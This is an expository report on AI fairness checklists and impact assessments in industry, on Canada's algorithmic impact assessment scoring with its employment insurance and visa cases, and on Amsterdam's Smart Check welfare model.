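By 2020, many companies had published ethical principles for AI, and some had turned them into checklists because the principles were too abstract to act on. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners on a better checklist. They used iterative co-design, in which a tool's future users help to draft and revise it.

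The resulting *AI Fairness Checklist* warns that looking at each demographic group separately can hide harm to people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a face-analysis program is tested on 100 people from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin, and it gets 32 of the darker-skinned women wrong and nobody else. Separate tables by sex and skin colour would show error rates of 16% for women and 16% for people with darker skin. Neither table would show the 32% error rate for darker-skinned women. Gebru and colleagues cite a test that found a similar pattern in three commercial products that guessed people's gender from photographs. The products were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men, but made errors on up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

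Madaio and colleagues warn that practitioners may misuse a checklist that does not meet their needs. Later authors cite their study in support of broader warnings. According to *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), people may ignore a tool that fits neither their daily work nor their employer's incentives. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, describe the risk of box-ticking, where people answer every question and assume they have met the ethical requirement by doing so.

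A developer can tick a box without doing the full check even when she is acting in good faith. Suppose she has to launch a product on Friday and must confirm on the checklist that she has tested it on every group of users. Testing would take two weeks, which she doesn't have. She can delay the launch and explain this to her manager, or she can take a quick look at the data and tick the box. Rewording the checklist would not give her more time to test.

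Prégent and Grinbaum use a checklist only to start a conversation. In their three-hour training sessions, small groups go through a deliberately incomplete list, add to it, and argue about which problems are most serious. This makes people less likely to tick boxes without thinking, but it requires an employer willing to pay several people to spend an afternoon in discussion.

Practitioners also adapt checklists to their own work. Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* because general-purpose checklists often lack the detail a particular product needs. Deng and colleagues report that data scientists and product managers in the study rewrote items and built them into tools they already used. Deng and colleagues consider this progress, since earlier research found that fairness checklists rarely became part of daily work. They are probably right,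 although teams that are free to rewrite the questions may also remove the awkward ones.

### Microsoft's template

Microsoft publicly released its Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template in June 2022. According to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), the company developed it after discussions with internal collaborators. Johnson and Heidari (2023), who tested the template on students for *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, write that Microsoft required an assessment for all of its AI products.

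According to *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), the template covers information about the system, its risks, measures to reduce them, and a summary of its impact. One product that Johnson and Heidari's students had to imagine was a video chatbot that conducts first interviews with job candidates. A team filling in the template for this chatbot would describe it and choose an option for the role of humans in it. The team might then write that the chatbot could misunderstand candidates with strong accents, and propose letting any candidate ask for a human interviewer. Near the end, the team would mark which of the template's goals apply to the product.

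Most of the template consists of open questions, so a team can describe harms that the template's designers never thought of. But one student noted that the result then depends "heavily on the reliability and creativity of the person/team filling it out". Other students found yes or no too crude for deciding whether a goal applied. Several complained that the template helped them find harms but gave little guidance on what to do about them. In the example, the team would have to decide without guidance whether offering a human interviewer is enough, or whether candidates would fear that asking for one counts against them.

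The form also suited some products better than others. Students assessing a general-purpose video chatbot reported that parts of the form did not seem to apply. One student found it hard to choose a single role for humans because several options could apply. Another called the form better suited to "more fleshed out products rather than just ideas", which is the timing problem Collingridge described. A team could answer what it can at the start and return to the form as the design takes shape, which is close to what Johnson and Heidari recommend.

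They chose to study such forms because many of the best known had appeared without any public evaluation of whether they worked. A company can meet the first test of success, completion, by requiring every team to fill in the template. To judge the other three, outsiders would need to see the completed forms and what the teams did next.

### 107 assessments at a streaming company

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 assessments and interviewed eight employees at an audio-streaming platform that operates in more than 180 countries. In 2021 the platform set central requirements for teams that build algorithms. Each product team then got a trained representative, who helped it answer more than two dozen questions. For example, the team had to describe the realistic worst case if the system made errors, and say whether the training data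 represented its users.

Many answers were specific. One system compiled an artist's best tracks automatically, but ignored artists with too few songs. Recommendations could be less relevant in countries where the service had just launched and had little listening data, a case of representation bias. Search could work less well for people who typed in languages other than English. Fraud detection could produce false positives and cut off genuine subscribers. Teams noticed some of these problems because their training had distinguished harms of allocation, in which people lose money or opportunities, from harms of representation, in which a system demeans or misrepresents them.

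Some teams described changes they had made or planned, such as removing features or data, retraining models, and changing the pool of songs from which a system chose. Ashar and colleagues also credit the assessments with improvements to search and recommendations, less use of unnecessary data, and additional safety mechanisms. This is the best evidence in this section that a self-completed form can affect design, but it is limited. The paper does not report how many of the 107 assessments led to a change, or compare these teams with others that completed no form, so the teams might have made the same changes anyway. All the evidence comes from the company's own employees, and Ashar and colleagues leave direct contact with people who may have been harmed to future work.

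Teams met several obstacles:

- **Measurement.** They could often measure a difference between groups, but didn't know how large it had to be before they should act. Some systems had to respond within a tenth of a second, which limited the tests they could run.
- **Old systems.** Reorganisations had left some teams with software that they did not fully understand. For such systems the assessment came years after the design stage.
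- **Dependence on other teams.** A problem could start in data from another team, which had its own priorities and no obligation to fix it.
- **Time.** Teams identified useful work in their assessments and then postponed it in favour of other product goals, especially if the company's leaders had not made it a priority.

The representatives could help with some of this. They helped teams complete the assessments, reviewed them, and planned the work that followed. Metcalf and colleagues would not call this a separate forum, because the same person assisted the team and judged its answers. The representatives could also only advise and persuade, since product leaders decided what the engineers did next.

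Ashar and colleagues also found that telling employees that assessments were "the right thing to do" did not always motivate them, especially if they saw the process as overhead. Concrete tasks and recognition from leaders worked better. The researchers recommend including this work in performance reviews, so that a developer who spends two weeks on testing doesn't look less productive than a colleague who skipped it.

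### What has become routine, and what still fails

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. In the early studies, this work usually depended on a few enthusiasts. Developers found biases by accident or tested for them after a public scandal, and many had never heard of the tools that researchers showed them.

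Studies since 2023 describe regular fairness tests, specialised jobs, internal audits and mandatory checklists. Some teams now look for bias in the training data while they are still defining the problem, which is the right time to catch a label like the hospital algorithm's. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

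More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners lack the necessary training, even when responsible AI is part of their job. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex but overlooked possible proxies for it. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used selected measures to argue that the model was fair. These measures define fairness differently, so a biased model can easily pass one of them.

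Developers also have little incentive to complete checklists. More than 120 papers mention a lack of organisational support. Product teams set the timetable, and leaders resist anything that delays a launch. Start-ups have the least time to spare because they may run out of money. There may be nobody in a company responsible for keeping a document up to date, and a company that wants to test a product for bias may not have the necessary data because another company holds it.

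More than 100 papers also report that the available tools and guidance are too general for the product being built. For example, a fairness toolkit that can compare error rates between men and women in systems that sort people into categories is of little use to a team whose chatbot sometimes speaks to grieving customers in a cheerful tone. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something designed for a particular application, field or stage of development.

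Few researchers have tested whether any of this improves AI systems, so the review covers that question less. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with an average of 27 participants. Only two papers reported controlled experiments. Interviews can show why a developer skipped a form, but a developer who found the form helpful may still have built the same system without it. A stronger test would randomly give the form to half of a group of similar teams, then have outside experts judge all the designs without knowing which teams used it. This would be expensive, and companies might not want outsiders to see unfinished products.

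Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they reviewed, so they were partly assessing their own field's success. This is less worrying because they report the field's failures prominently. A more serious limit is that most of the studies concern older predictive systems. The review calls for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where rapid development may create different problems.

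Deng and colleagues advise companies to build checks into their existing product reviews and launch decisions, and to name the people responsible for the outcome. They warn against leaving the work until just before or after launch. They also want developers to have a clear route for raising concerns. A developer facing a deadline would then know whom to tell, and that person would have the authority to postpone the launch.

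They suggest that lawmakers make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, since a rigid template is easier to satisfy on paper. They fear that AI laws will produce the same "symbolic compliance" as American anti-discrimination law. Companies responded to that law's vague duties by creating personnel procedures, and courts accepted the procedures as evidence of good conduct even where little had changed. A company could still report trivial changes under the suggested law, so an outsider would have to judge whether the changes mattered. Still, the prospect of regulation has led companies to hire specialists and write internal rules before any enforcement began.

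### Trials of better prompts

Some researchers have tried to improve the forms, or what developers see before they complete them. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed meetings at a technology organisation in 2023 and found that developers with no particular interest in ethics mostly ignored its forms. One data scientist traced her data sources because she needed to for her own task, but skipped the sections on fairness. One team completed its forms afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied.

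The researchers then used a language model to write short stories about harm that a developer's own kind of system could cause. In one, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the one disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours. The story shows how a reasonable proxy, here the number of trips, can fail a vulnerable person.

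Nahar and colleagues compared such stories with plainer ones in an experiment with 29 practitioners. Those who read the more striking stories spent ten times as long identifying harms, found five times as many new categories of harm, and reflected more deeply on their work. The experiment didn't measure whether their designs improved. Developers need to spend time looking for harms to find them, but a longer list isn't always better, and stories written to be severe and surprising could draw attention to rare disasters and away from dull, common problems such as missing telephone calls.

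Developers can also use AI to help them brainstorm a system's possible effects. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 participants. Teams listed the possible effects of a chatbot companion and of a system for allocating donated kidneys, some with help from AI and some without. They also proposed ways to reduce the risks. AI help improved the quality of the results and the participants' experience for the chatbot, but made little difference to quality for the kidney system. The researchers judged, among other things, whether the listed effects were plausible and unusual, and asked participants whether they felt in control. They did not measure whether AI help would lead anyone to build a better system.

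The kidney result matters because mistakes there could be fatal. Newer models contain more medical knowledge and might do better, but some of what a team needs to know, such as which patients tend to miss a hospital's calls, may not be written down anywhere. Participants preferred to choose when to ask the AI for help. They used it less to come up with ideas than to sort them and choose remedies, which suggests a tool should let people think for themselves before it makes suggestions.

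Johnson and Heidari compared three whole forms in an 80-minute class in March 2023, with 38 students playing product managers, machine-learning scientists and representatives of users. Each team completed Microsoft's template, a form from a council of US government technology officials, or the Canadian government's mandatory questionnaire. Afterwards, half of the students chose a different value than before as the most urgent for their product. The class's average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers ran no significance tests. Every team completed a form, so discussion alone might have had the same effect.

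This study, too, measured opinions and lists of concerns. Its most useful finding is that people seem to notice the harms that a form names. Five students who had used Microsoft's template newly listed stereotyping among their main concerns, and no student with another form did. Several who had used the US form worried about children, whom only that form mentioned. The people who write a form therefore have some influence over which harms a team will overlook. A student who had used the Canadian form complained that no question made the team consider which groups the system could harm disproportionately.

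Other trials have asked people what they think of a new tool. In the 2024 study by Bogucka and colleagues, 13 AI practitioners and compliance experts judged a report based on a new template to be more complete than a conventional one. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, made cards that help designers weigh values against possible harms. They surveyed 30 designers and interviewed 12, and opinions were favourable, but they did not measure the designs themselves. Designers found the first version inconvenient because it was on a separate website, so the researchers moved the cards into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use. This small change addresses one of the most common reasons people don't use such tools.

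An assessment also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Impact Assessment Card* condenses a long report into a short card that lists a system's benefits, risks and safeguards in plain words. Bogucka and colleagues gave either the card or the full report to 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public, and asked them to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The study measured the quality of the participants' advice, which is closer to a real decision than a list of harms, but none of them had to decide whether to build the system.

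## Canada's mandatory questionnaire

Since April 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and publish the results before they use a new automated system to make or support decisions about people or businesses. The answers produce a score that determines which safeguards the system needs.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the questionnaire mandatory. The secretariat sets administrative rules for other departments and also maintains the questionnaire. According to its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that helps with a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final choice. The directive exempts systems still in a test environment.

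### How the points add up

The 2026 version of the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Riskier answers add more points, up to a total of 169.

| Part | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the people the programme serves, any need for new legal authority | 10 | 22 |
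| System | What it can do, who developed it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning, how it uses characteristics such as sex | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, equality, health, finances and the environment, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security, accuracy and bias | 16 | 55 |

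Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points in total, cover mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce the risks. Four of them concern consultation (up to 10 points), and the other 37 concern data quality, fair procedure and privacy (up to 67 points).

The team's final score is its risk score, reduced by 15% if the team earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The final score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that.

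The team should complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase, when it can still use the result to plan safeguards. It answers all the questions again shortly before the system goes into use, to confirm that the answers match what it built, and publishes this second version in English and French on the government's open data website. If the system changes later, the team should update its answers. Completing the questionnaire twice is sensible, because the team knows little about the system at the start and can't change much by the end. But departments have to publish only the final version, so outsiders usually can't compare the two to see whether the first one changed the design.

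### What each level requires

The table lists the main requirements of the directive as amended in 2023. Gender-based Analysis Plus is the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects people of different genders, ages, races and abilities.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
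| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Notice that a system is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Explanation | General explanation online | Individual explanation of any refusal | Individual explanation of any refusal | Individual explanation of any refusal |
| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
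| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, repeated courses and proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must set up tests for bias in the data and the model before launch, monitor the outcomes, consult their lawyers from the concept stage, and tell people how to challenge a decision.

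The government revised the directive again in June 2025. A draft circulated beforehand, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed additions at the lower levels, including a notice and basic training at Level I and approval by a senior official at Levels I and II. The draft kept the rule that a human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV. Systems already in use had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for applying American guidance on AI risk in Canada.

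The approval row shows who can stop a project. At Level IV, the department needs outside approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. At Level III, the department's most senior civil servant decides. The official responsible for the questionnaire is normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that wants the system, so below Level IV the department largely assesses its own projects.

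### How a Level III system becomes Level II

Suppose a department plans a system that recommends who should receive a disability benefit, and its answers to the risk questions add up to 90 points. That is 53% of 169, which puts the system in Level III. The team has also documented its tests, kept an audit trail and completed a privacy assessment, among other things, and earns 62 mitigation points. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, it has just qualified for the deduction:

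90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%.

The system is now in Level II. Under the 2023 requirements, a human no longer has to make the final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system.

The precautions that earn the deduction are different from those it removes, though a department arguably deserves some credit for taking them. An audit trail helps an investigator work out what went wrong with a claim, whereas an officer who reads the file might prevent the mistake. The deduction is also all or nothing. With 61 mitigation points the same system would have stayed in Level III, so a team near the threshold has a strong reason to find one more safeguard it can claim.

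The deduction could affect many projects. It lowers any risk score of 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II. Scores of 129 to 149 fall from Level IV to Level III, which moves approval from ministers to the department itself.

Consultation has little weight in this calculation. A team that consults nobody can still earn 67 of the 77 mitigation points, or 87%, and qualify for the deduction, though it can lose only five of those 67 points. A department can therefore reach the government's threshold for well-managed risk without speaking to anyone the system will affect. Neither the duty to consult lawyers nor the peer review requires involving those people.

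The secretariat's guidance on unknown answers is a more serious weakness. The secretariat tells teams to "select the lowest score option" when they don't know an answer, as it did in an earlier version of the page for the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure it has. But on the risk questions, a team that doesn't know about a danger gets the same score as if the danger were absent.

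Unknown answers can change a system's level. In the version of the form used for the employment insurance assessment described below, a system got four points if it used data from several sources and four more if it connected to other IT systems. Suppose the disability team doesn't yet know either answer at the start of design and enters "no" for both, and that "no" scores zero. Its system would get 82 points instead of 90, putting it at 49% and Level II before any deduction for safeguards.

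The team plans its safeguards and consultations from the first assessment, so gaps in it matter even if, as the secretariat could reply, early answers are always incomplete and the second assessment will correct them. By then, changes may be expensive. The opposite rule, under which an unknown answer gets the highest score, would give teams a reason to find out.

### A model that closes benefit claims

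Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how one team filled in an earlier version of the form. The department runs employment insurance, which pays benefits to people who have lost their income from work. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 such tasks have come in each year since 2013, and during the pandemic the number rose to more than 1.7 million.

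The department trained a model to predict whether recalculating a claim that had ended or gone dormant would raise the benefit, lower it, or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the cases with no predicted change so that officers could spend their time on the others.

The assessment gave the model 30 risk points and put it in Level I. Eighteen of the points came from questions about data, including four each for using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems. None of the eighteen related to bias. The team rated the effects on rights, equality, health, finances and the environment as "little to no impact", which added one point each.

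The team answered "No" when asked whether clients in this line of business were "particularly vulnerable", although these clients depend on a benefit because they have lost their income. It was also asked about trade-offs between the interests of clients and the programme, and wrote: "No trade-offs. This model benefits client interest and support program objectives."

The team reported that it had documented processes for testing its datasets for bias, which earned two mitigation points, but that this information was not public. It had not done a Gender-based Analysis Plus of the data. It had consulted colleagues in policy, law, data governance, communications and privacy, but nobody outside the federal government. A reader learns that some process for testing the data exists, but not which groups the team compared or what it found.

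The assessment names the worst case, in which the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person is entitled to a higher benefit. Suppose Marc's former employer corrects his earnings record a year after his claim ended, which entitles him to another $800. The model predicts no change, and the department closes the task. Level I requires no notice, so nobody has to tell Marc that a model was involved or that there was anything to recalculate. He can challenge the result, and an officer would recalculate his benefit if he asked about his file, but he has no reason to ask.

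The assessment doesn't make clear how often this happens. It gives the model's accuracy in identifying claims with no change as 90%. This could mean that the model finds 90 of every 100 claims that need no change, which wouldn't show how many people like Marc it misses. Or it could mean that 90 of every 100 claims it marks as unchanged are marked correctly, in which case closing 100,000 of them would result in 10,000 mistakes, some of them underpayments. The team didn't give separate error rates for underpayments and overpayments, or for different groups of claimants.

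The department planned some useful safeguards. Officers could override the model, and staff would check a random sample of the claims it marked as unchanged. This is a good way to measure the important errors, which are claims that needed a change but were marked as unchanged. The backlog also caused harm, because people who were owed money had to wait behind thousands of claims that needed no change.

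But the written answers suggest that nobody used the form to think about Marc. The team gave the same two sentences about reducing the backlog in answer to six questions, including why the department chose automation, why the effects would be brief, and why the model would have little effect on rights or equality. In answer to the question about the environment, the team wrote that officers would be able to focus on work that affects clients.

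An outside expert might have objected to these answers, but Level I requires no peer review. A team that underestimates its system's risks can therefore avoid the review that would have caught the mistake. Any scheme that bases the level of scrutiny on the applicant's own answers has this weakness. The directive could reduce it by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to reviewers.

### Peer review of a visa system

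Systems with higher scores require peer review, which a 2025 Government of Canada guide describes as experts examining the questionnaire and its supporting documents for accuracy, technical soundness and ethical problems. The reviewers may come from universities, civil society organisations, companies or other parts of government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also recommends that departments include people from affected groups in these consultations where possible. The department must publish the review or a summary before launch, but the 2023 directive does not oblige it to accept the reviewers' advice.

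A visa system at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada shows what such a review can add. The system sorts visitor applications from abroad by complexity and automatically finds applicants eligible in some of the simpler cases. An officer still screens those applicants and makes the final decision, and only officers can refuse anyone. Officers don't see the system's rules or its analysis, which should keep them from just following it.

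*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's assessment and the peer review with what applicants wrote online. The assessment put the system in Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It gave few details about what information the system uses or how it defines complexity. The department consulted more widely than the employment insurance team, including academics, immigration lawyers and the privacy commissioner's office, but like that team it kept much of the material on bias testing private.

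The National Research Council, a federal research agency, did the peer review and published much more about the model. The model is a decision tree, a series of simple rules that a person can follow from start to finish. Refusals were a small share of the cases, so high overall accuracy could have masked errors on them. According to the reviewers, the department dealt with this by using fewer of the common cases in training. The reviewers supported its plan to retrain the model every three months.

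The reviewers recommended experimenting with more complex methods, including neural networks, but the department kept the decision tree because its decisions were easier to explain. This is one of the few documented exchanges between a Canadian department and its reviewers. The department may have been right to decline the advice, but the exchange shows that the advice was not binding.

The review focused more on how the department built the model than on the data used to train it. The training cases included refusals, so the model apparently learned from officers' past decisions. If officers had refused applicants from some countries too readily, the training labels would carry that bias, however clear the decision tree was. According to Das and colleagues, the assessment discussed bias testing for gender but said little about nationality or wealth, the characteristics that applicants worried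 about most.

### What applicants worried about

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. A program sorted them into 42 topics, and the researchers read the three that clearly concerned visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the posts.

Many applicants tried to work out rules that nobody had explained to them. One described a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour stop on the way to Japan. The friend had reported C$1,500 for the stop and was refused on the grounds that his finances were insufficient. Others asked whether an American visa would speed things up, or whether a family should apply together. Applicants with common problems could learn from others' experiences, but those with unusual cases found less help.

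Applicants also worried about the wait. One saw the official processing time grow from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, but officers had already refused them once. The assessment treats a refusal as reversible, and she could apply again, but if the visa arrived in January, her parents would already have missed the birth. The form includes a question about how long an effect lasts, but a department can describe the refusal's effect as short without considering what the family missed.

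Das and colleagues also argue that the system benefits applicants unequally, because it speeds up simple applications but does little for people with complicated ones, who may already wait the longest. That is plausible, although officers who spend less time on simple cases might have more time for the rest.

The posts can't show that the system caused any of these problems. Applicants don't know how it sorted their applications, officers made every refusal, and processing times depend on staffing and on how many people apply. People who had trouble are also more likely to post on Reddit than those whose visas arrived on time. The study shows which questions the official documents don't answer. To find out whether the system changed anything for applicants, the department could publish waiting times and approval rates by nationality from before and after its introduction.

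### Few assessments for many systems

It is hard to say how many departments comply. Soon after the directive took effect, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. Since then, the employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the national police have been among the bodies to assess their systems, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

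In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. The paper found few completed impact assessments among the entries, and it cites an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a published government assessment.

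These numbers don't give a rate of compliance. About 86% of the systems in the register are for government employees, and many only translate, search or summarise documents, so the directive may not apply to them. Of all the registered systems, 44% were still in development, and their teams may not yet have had to publish anything. A fair calculation would count only systems in use that help decide something about a person or business. These are hard to identify because the register's entries mostly describe what a system can do and often leave out how officers use it.

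For example, the border agency's SSAName3 flags travellers and goods it rates as high risk, and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers check a flag before acting on it. A wrongly flagged person would learn little from the register about how to correct the mistake.

The register also omits Chinook, at least under that name. Immigration officers have used this tool since 2018 to condense visa files and process applications faster. Lawyers complained that it led to generic refusals. The department replies that Chinook is a spreadsheet tool that makes no decisions and is not AI. That may explain why it isn't in an AI register, but the directive covers more than AI. It defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers",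 so a spreadsheet could qualify.

According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled the register from published impact assessments, requests under the access-to-information law, answers to questions in Parliament and other existing records. This suggests that the government had no complete list of its own. It describes the register as an early version and has asked for comments. An accurate register would make the questionnaire easier to enforce, because anyone could see which systems lacked an assessment.

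When a system has both a register entry and an assessment, the assessment is more useful. The register describes the employment insurance model as identifying cases where a recalculation would change nothing. Only the assessment gives the 90% figure and the worst case, and shows that the department consulted nobody outside government before completing the form.

### The government's case, and its revisions

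The government argues that a common questionnaire lets it match safeguards to risk. A chatbot that helps someone find a form doesn't need two outside experts and the approval of ministers, whereas a system that could end someone's disability benefit might. World Privacy Forum (2024) quotes one explanation of the scoring that also links safeguards to risk, but warns that people can misread a score or give it too much weight, especially if the guidance is poor. Still, without points, each department would decide for itself how much scrutiny its project deserved, while outsiders can look up the consequences of a Canadian score.

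The secretariat has also changed the rules in response to criticism. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of publication as a problem. In April 2023 the government began requiring departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review before launch. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) also announced stronger rules on bias testing, added questions about people with disabilities, and extended the directive to systems for hiring and managing public servants.

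During the same review, people consulted by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked for a public register, stronger oversight and better assessments. The register did not appear until 2025. In June of that year, the secretariat added more detailed questions and more space for explanations. The 2026 version covers how well a system works for people with different combinations of personal characteristics. This partly fills a gap that a student in Johnson and Heidari's trial noticed in the Canadian form. The extra space won't help much if teams paste the same paragraph into several answers.

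It is less clear how enforcement has changed. The 2023 directive allows the Treasury Board to impose any consequence that the law on financial administration permits. The 2024 draft dropped that section and proposed instead that the secretariat monitor how departments apply the directive, and recommend improvements. Before using a system, a department would also have had to send the secretariat a summary of how it was fair, effective and transparent. Departments would have had to record complaints, unexpected effects and each time an officer overrode a system, and to correct the problems these revealed. Unlike answers on the form, such records would show how a system treats people after launch.

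Publication also helps people outside government, such as lawyers. A lawyer whose client was refused a visa could learn from the assessment that the system never refuses applications, and focus on the officer's reasons. A lawyer who advised unemployed people could learn that the department may close a recalculation without an officer looking at it, and that an inquiry leads to a proper recalculation. She could then tell Marc to ask about his file. But the published form would be of little use to her if she suspected that the model made more mistakes with some groups of claimants, because the department kept its bias testing private.

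## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare algorithm

From 2019 to 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that scored applications for welfare benefits so that investigators could focus on those most likely to contain serious errors. The city consulted privacy officials, academics, a consulting firm and benefit recipients. It tested the model for bias, found some, and corrected it. The city then tried the model on real applications, found bias again, and abandoned it.

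Unlike the Canadian departments, which kept much of their bias testing private, Amsterdam gave its code, documents and results to Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates such systems. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. Lighthouse worked with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, and their joint article, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), is the fullest account of the project. Evidence like this is unusual, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes how few independent evaluations exist of the AI that governments have deployed in welfare and employment.

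### Two Dutch scandals

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents receiving childcare benefit. Over six years officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. Amnesty International's *AINL 2023 briefing algoritmebeleid* (2023) names a discriminatory algorithm as one cause of the scandal, while Lighthouse considers the extent of the algorithm's role unclear.

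The software's role was clearer in Rotterdam, which used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and each year investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, command of Dutch, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, one with everybody listed as a man and the other with everybody listed as a woman, and compared the scores. It ran similar tests on the other inputs. The model rated women, parents, young people, and people with poor Dutch as more suspicious.

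Rotterdam's programmers had written a script to check whether the model selected too many people from certain groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city also said it suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias it could not remove. If so, the city checked for bias only after several years of investigating people based on their scores.

Amsterdam had previously used a questionable tool of its own, the Fraud Scorecard, which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

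### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall, or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

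The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

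Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first screening. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits, and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff can see what raised a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one enforcement officer would check the flag, another would investigate, and an employee of a different department would make the decision.

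The model was trained on data from about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether each application had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that staff had applied this label subjectively, so there was a risk of label bias from the start, and leaving out nationality would not remove it.

The data also included only people already chosen for investigation. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A model trained on such data overestimates how common serious errors are, which probably caused problems later.

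### The experts approved and the recipients objected

Amsterdam completed several assessments, including a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment and the Dutch human rights questionnaire for algorithms. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also wrote a guide to fairness in 2022, *The Fairness Handbook*. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026) lists it among the many frameworks that Dutch public bodies have produced in response to worries about discrimination.

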